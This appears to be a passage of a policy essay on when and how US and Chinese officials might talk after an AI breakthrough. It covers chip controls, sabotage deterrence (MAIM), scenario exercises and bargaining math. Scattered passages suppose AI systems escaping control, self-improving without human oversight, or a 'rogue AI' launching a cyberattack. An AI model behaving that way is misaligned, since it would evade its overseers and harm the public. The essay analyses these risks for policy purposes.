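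| Diplomacy | Treasury and State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Access to the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

CAISI has the US government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one, and its agreements with AI companies are voluntary. Its position in Washington is also insecure. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new executive order, but it published its assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities in July.

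Treasury Secretary Bessent was put in charge of the AI dialogue with China because it grew out of the trade negotiations he was already leading. He has Trump's confidence, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The NSA has expertise and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China.

China has no single body for the subject either. The foreign ministry can discuss principles, but it relies on outside experts and has no power over the security services, the planners or the military. China's counterpart to CAISI is a network of institutes called CnAISDA, which doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. Some of the officials with the most influence on Xi's decisions may rarely meet Americans. Beijing's negotiators could therefore agree to something in good faith and then find that another ministry won't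 carry it out.

Asia Society suggested that technical bodies discuss tests under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. The talks could start with hacking and biological misuse, which both governments already recognise as dangers. Preventing the spread of nuclear, biological and radiological weapons may be even easier to discuss, because neither country wants other groups to get them. Since 2024, American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such risks in a top-secret setting. Holding talks might also lead each government to put someone in charge.

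But Asia Society expected all this to take at least one to two years. Chinese companies could catch up with an American breakthrough before the two governments decide who should discuss it. A government that waits for a perfect delegation will miss the first months after a breakthrough, so it would do better to name a few people now and let them work with borrowed experts.

### What companies gain from a race

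AI companies have commercial reasons to describe their work as a race between nations. A company can argue that China is about to overtake the United States, so safety reviews are dangerous delays and the company deserves government contracts or help with electricity. Asia Society reported that some people see even the voluntary reviews in the June order as a first step toward licensing, and that policymakers who think mainly about competition with China are more concerned about this.

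In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", a phrase Thorbecke dismissed as hollow. Altman told Fortune that a deal between Trump and Xi would not be hard and would be "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that he also suggested both leaders should get a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

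These statements suggest that companies don't simply want a race, but they don't show that the companies would accept inspectors or give up a profitable model. A company that is ahead can also benefit from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind. Officials should therefore ask companies for facts about their models, but not let them decide whether a call is worthwhile.

Chinese companies have their own interests. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Some Chinese companies also gain when Washington restricts American models. After the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, Asia Society thought other countries might look more closely at Chinese open-source models, which Washington can't switch off.

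### Can AI talks stay separate from trade and Taiwan?

American officials wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Their priority was a joint working group of people with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI instead became one item in the New York trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng.

Handling AI through trade talks has some advantages. The talks brought together two senior men whom their presidents trusted, and they produced the first official AI dialogue in more than two years. They also allow a larger bargain, since the leader in AI may have to offer the follower something in return for restraint, and tariffs and chips are what the two governments have to trade. In Geneva, where the Americans would discuss only safety, the Chinese had little reason to engage.

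A quarrel over something else can halt talks on AI. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled military talks and suspended talks on climate change, though both governments had said they shared an interest in the climate. Beijing agreed to resume the climate talks that November, after Xi and Biden met. Three months is a long interruption when the American lead in AI is so short. Holding the AI talks separately would not fully protect them, since the climate talks were separate too.

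Cold War rivals sometimes kept cooperating during a conflict. In May 1972, the United States mined the harbour at Haiphong in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and less than three weeks later Washington and Moscow signed their first agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons. More recently, Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. The notices were a small burden on Russia, whereas the treaty involved inspections and limits on weapons.

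An AI incident channel is more like the launch notices. It has a fair chance of surviving a trade dispute if civilian technical staff run it and meet on fixed dates, whatever happens between their leaders. Bessent and He could set it up and then hand it over to those staff. It would be less likely to survive a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing might cut contact to show its anger.

An agreement to slow down could never be fully separate from the disputes over trade and Taiwan. It would have to limit the same chips that the two governments argue about in their trade talks, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. A Chinese blockade of the island would threaten America's supply of compute, and a limit on compute would affect how each side judged its chances in a war. Negotiators would have to deal with these connections openly, which is one more reason for the smaller channel not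 to wait for the larger deal. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and a lapse would soon show whether the two governments' AI officials still answer each other.

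## When should the call be made, and what are the alternatives?

Instead of calling, a government that hears of a rival's breakthrough can race harder, deny the rival chips, threaten to sabotage the rival's programme, or slow down alone and hope the rival does too. It can also combine any of these with a call, so it matters how each affects the chances of talking later.

### Racing harder

In an exercise that RAND ran six times, players advising the US president heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules. Some also saw a case for giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

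Racing is worthwhile only if the extra lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, noted that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argued that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. Percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, but estimates of the lead in months are also short. His argument is weakest for AI that speeds up AI research, because the first country to build it might keep its lead, though such a system would also be the most dangerous to rush.

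During a race, waiting usually makes the call harder, because both sides have less time and more reason to expect the worst of each other. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, the time for arms control shrinks as the race speeds up, and governments turn to coercion, according to Abiri's summary. But a country that calls before it has built anything has no capability it can offer to hold back.

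A game-theory report from RAND suggests that countries will have reason to keep speeding up AI development until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This is demanding, because each government must see the danger, know that the other sees it, and know that the other knows they both do. They can see the danger by reading the same research, but they need some kind of communication to be sure of each other's views. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

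### Is China racing?

In a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander described China's AI strategy as "fast follow". America then had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one to two years. By his account, China planned to catch up in chipmaking over ten years and keep the gap manageable in the meantime by smuggling chips and stealing American advances. It hoped to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America did. He concluded that the Chinese didn't really believe in superintelligence, since a country that did would not accept being a year or two behind.

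*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise judged in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But China may be following because it has too few chips to lead, whatever its leaders believe. Z.ai's wish for a "fully self-training" model and the November warning in *Qiushi* also suggest that some influential people in China take self-improving AI seriously.

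If China isn't racing to superintelligence, the United States would be taking serious risks in a crash programme to beat it, and the programme might prompt China to start racing. A badly worded call could do the same. Beria neglected the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced the American one, and Beijing might react similarly if an American official said that superintelligence would decide the century. It would be safer to begin by asking what China is building, and to concentrate on dangers that both governments already recognise, such as hacking.

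### Denying chips

Chip controls probably affect the American lead more than any safety rule now under discussion. Alexander used the think tank IFP's projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| Chinese access to advanced American chips | New American compute compared with new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No legal sales and no smuggling | 31 times as much |
| No legal sales, but smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times as much |
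| Washington allows sales | About twice as much |

By comparison, he estimated that the main American safety proposals would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

Chinese companies had also been using American chips remotely, in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, covers this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

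The controls have produced a shorter lead than one would expect from the chip numbers. Most estimates for 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind, not one to two years. This is probably partly because Chinese companies can learn from American methods and train on American models' answers.

The controls may also make a war over Taiwan more likely. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, the journalist Robert Wright pointed out that China used to share the output of Taiwan's chip factories, which gave it a reason to avoid a war that might disable them. Now the United States and its allies get most of the advanced chips, so China has less to lose. If the United States seemed close to AGI and China did not, China could even come to want the factories disabled.

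It is less clear whether chip controls prevent a later call. Many Chinese analysts see them as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and the analysts in CNA expected the latest controls to strain relations, but the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead. Controls also give Washington something to trade, although it refused to do so in Geneva. As Alexander noted, location tags on chips would help catch smugglers now and could later help inspectors monitor a pause.

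### Threatening sabotage

A follower that can't catch up might try to stop the leader from getting further ahead. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

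The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have reason to sabotage a country's attempt to build superintelligence. The country will either control the superintelligence, and could then threaten its rivals, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the rivals threaten sabotage, the country may decide not to try.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney divided the argument into three claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

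| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it would slow American AI by at least six months. They come from one researcher, but they show how many conditions must be met for such a slowdown to happen. The attacks he considered range from hacking and cutting cables to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thought the severe ones much less likely. The same reasoning applies if China leads and the United States is the saboteur.

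The main weakness is that neither side may know what would trigger an attack. Delaney noted that the leader could add compute a little at a time, so no single step would clearly justify a response. Wright worried that governments often fail to see how threatening their actions look to others. He suspected, for example, that American chip limits frightened China more than officials in Washington realised.

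Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja did say that sabotage would clearly be justified against a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They thought it would take months or years to produce superintelligence this way, leaving rivals time to act. But a company could begin such work inside its own data centres, and a rival would have to discover it before acting.

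Critics at RAND also argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that such a country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their answer gives a reason to think sabotage could delay a project, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would make a determined country stop.

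For MAIM to work, AI projects also have to stay vulnerable. Delaney listed measures that MAIM's supporters might favour, such as building data centres in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security could also let criminals and other governments steal the models.

Hendrycks and Khoja expected the threat of sabotage to lead to talks. They thought wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop violations, so a government that relied on deterrence would have a reason to develop inspections. Plan A depends on a similar idea, since each country could disable the other's new data centres. But a threat works only if the other side understands it, so two governments that rely on MAIM need to talk more about what each would not tolerate.

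If one government actually carried out the threat and secretly damaged the other's data centres, both would find it much harder to believe a later message that an AI break-in was an accident. The attacked government might also retaliate. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, but war would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

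### Slowing down alone

A government can also make its own companies slow down. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst and a China hawk, thought in July 2026 that the Trump administration had been right in principle to keep two powerful models off the market while it assessed them. But he argued that doing this routinely would slow the whole American industry, and China could take advantage. According to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he concluded that Washington would need either an enforceable, verifiable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare" to disrupt Chinese AI. He admitted that verifying a treaty would be "very hard".

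Harris's worry is reasonable for long delays, but some precautions cost so little that a leader can take them without waiting for anyone to agree. Alexander estimated that a company might spend $25 million testing a model for skills such as attacking infrastructure, compared with tens of billions to train one. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity could raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs.

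Precautions at home also help with a later call by easing Chinese doubts about whether Americans are really frightened. Alexander thought visible American caution could strengthen people in China who want their government to be careful too. But a leader that has already stopped has less to offer in return for a Chinese limit. It could instead announce a short delay and promise to extend it if the follower accepts a matching one.

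Another approach is to prepare for the race to go badly, whatever its speed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, rather than winning the race or slowing it. An incident channel and better protection for power grids would both fit well with this strategy.

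### Is it better to call from a lead or from near-parity?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans took it as a reason to race harder. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner half a mile from the finish, with the rival still at the start, might reasonably run. But if both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

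The argument depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose dominating the other country is worth 10, being dominated is worth −20, and cancelling the race is worth 0 to both. A country with a chance p of winning then values the race at 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, so it prefers to race only if p is above two thirds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the follower | What it takes to cancel the race |
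|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | −5 | Both stop |
| 60% | −2 | −8 | Both stop |
| 75% | 2.5 | −12.5 | The follower also gives the leader at least 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | −17 | The follower also gives the leader at least 7 |

In this example, the race leaves the two countries worse off by 10 in total whatever the odds, so together they always gain by cancelling it. When their chances are nearly equal, they can both stop without any other concessions. When the leader is likely to win, it will want something extra, such as concessions on trade, and the follower has more reason to agree. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning, it needs concessions worth at least 7, and the follower would give up to 17 to avoid the race.

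The strongest argument for negotiating from a lead is that the leader can get more in return for stopping, and the follower has more reason to accept. But the follower has to make concessions in return for a promise that the leader may soon be strong enough to break.

When the two countries are nearly even, neither has to pay the other, but they may disagree about who is likely to win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each values the race at 1 and refuses to cancel it, although they can't both be right. Trusted information about the other side's AI would help, but as in the race models, it could also tempt each side to cut corners if they kept racing.

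Goldstein and Salib acknowledged that an AI race might have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. That could happen if AI speeds up economic growth or military research. A country already ahead would then have more reason to race, while two countries close to a tie would gain little from their first steps. A lead of four to nine months is small for most purposes, but it might matter if AI began to improve itself.

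One proposal is a joint laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive, in which the two governments would share control and tax revenue equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Each would still have to check that the other wasn't secretly building something better. Trump has said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, so the proposal has little chance for now.

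### What players do in scenario exercises

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams play the United States, China and two AI companies over several simulated years. Teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator decides the results, including whether the most advanced AI is safe, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so.

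The rivals often negotiated near the end of a game, especially when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders realistically. By then they had little time, and they usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop AI together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the side that was ahead. No team delayed using the most advanced AI because of safety worries, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

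The facilitators concluded that the best results come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually signing treaties with strong verification. They also came to think that both sides need their independence guaranteed, because a country that expects to lose it may attack.

RAND's exercises are shorter, and their players usually play advisers to the American president. Rich Girven counted 52 sessions covering nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. RAND's centre for this work has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

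In the six sessions about a Chinese crash programme, players all had the same news from China but disagreed about whether to talk, and much depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues also found that players who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

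Another scenario began with a global cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found over four sessions that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government unsure whom to blame would have good reason to ask Beijing what it knew, even if it didn't fully trust the answer. In separate exercises, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that countries needed to cooperate but negotiated too slowly during the crisis.

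A government can't use this evidence to estimate how often a real call would succeed. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They ran 21 games in Britain, 7 in the United States, 8 online and none in China. The rules also let facilitators secretly ask each team whether it wanted to break an agreement, which made cheating easy to consider.

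A game's results can also reflect its designers' assumptions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The announcement resembles Wright's argument but isn't evidence for it, because it was the moderator's judgment.

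China's response is the hardest part to simulate. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Such an exercise is a poor way to learn whether a Chinese official would answer the phone, though it may be useful preparation for a cyberattack.

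The finding that late negotiations fail is somewhat more believable than the other findings, because two groups reached it with different exercises. But few of the players had negotiated with a real rival, and the exercises lasted hours rather than months.

### Before a breakthrough, just after it, or later

Before a breakthrough, neither government knows whether it will lead or follow. Each can therefore support rules that would protect whichever side falls behind, such as notice of a dangerous new capability or a promise not to use it against power grids. They also have time to develop inspections and choose the people who would handle a call. But busy leaders may see no reason to hurry. Washington also expects to lead, so it may see little value in protecting the follower, though the surprise over R1 is a reason to be less confident.

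Just after a breakthrough, leaders are paying attention but know little. The best call depends on the caller's position:

- A government that is ahead can warn the follower about dangers and say how it will and won't use the system. It knows more than anyone else about the breakthrough, and it can call before rumours persuade the follower that the system is even more powerful.
- A government that is behind should ask its questions early, before the leader has used the system to get further ahead, but it can't expect a full agreement within weeks.
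- A government that is unsure who leads should ask questions and put off bargaining. It might otherwise pay for restraint from a rival that has no breakthrough, or threaten one over a capability that doesn't exist.

If the model is public, a government can also test it before making any accusation, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. That took about a week, and officials could ask questions in the meantime.

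Once the leader is far ahead, it can offer more than before, but the follower has less reason to believe its promises. The follower may also have little left to bargain with except the threat of sabotage. A call could still prevent an attack if the leader offered to limit its own power in ways the follower could check. In *Intelligence Rising*, agreements that protected each government's independence were often necessary for a good outcome. Such an agreement would be hard to write during a crisis.

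A leader that expects its lead to grow does better to call before it is far ahead than to wait for better terms, because its promises are easier to believe while the follower can still punish it for breaking them. A leader that expects its lead to shrink also has reason to call early, because the follower will offer less as it catches up.
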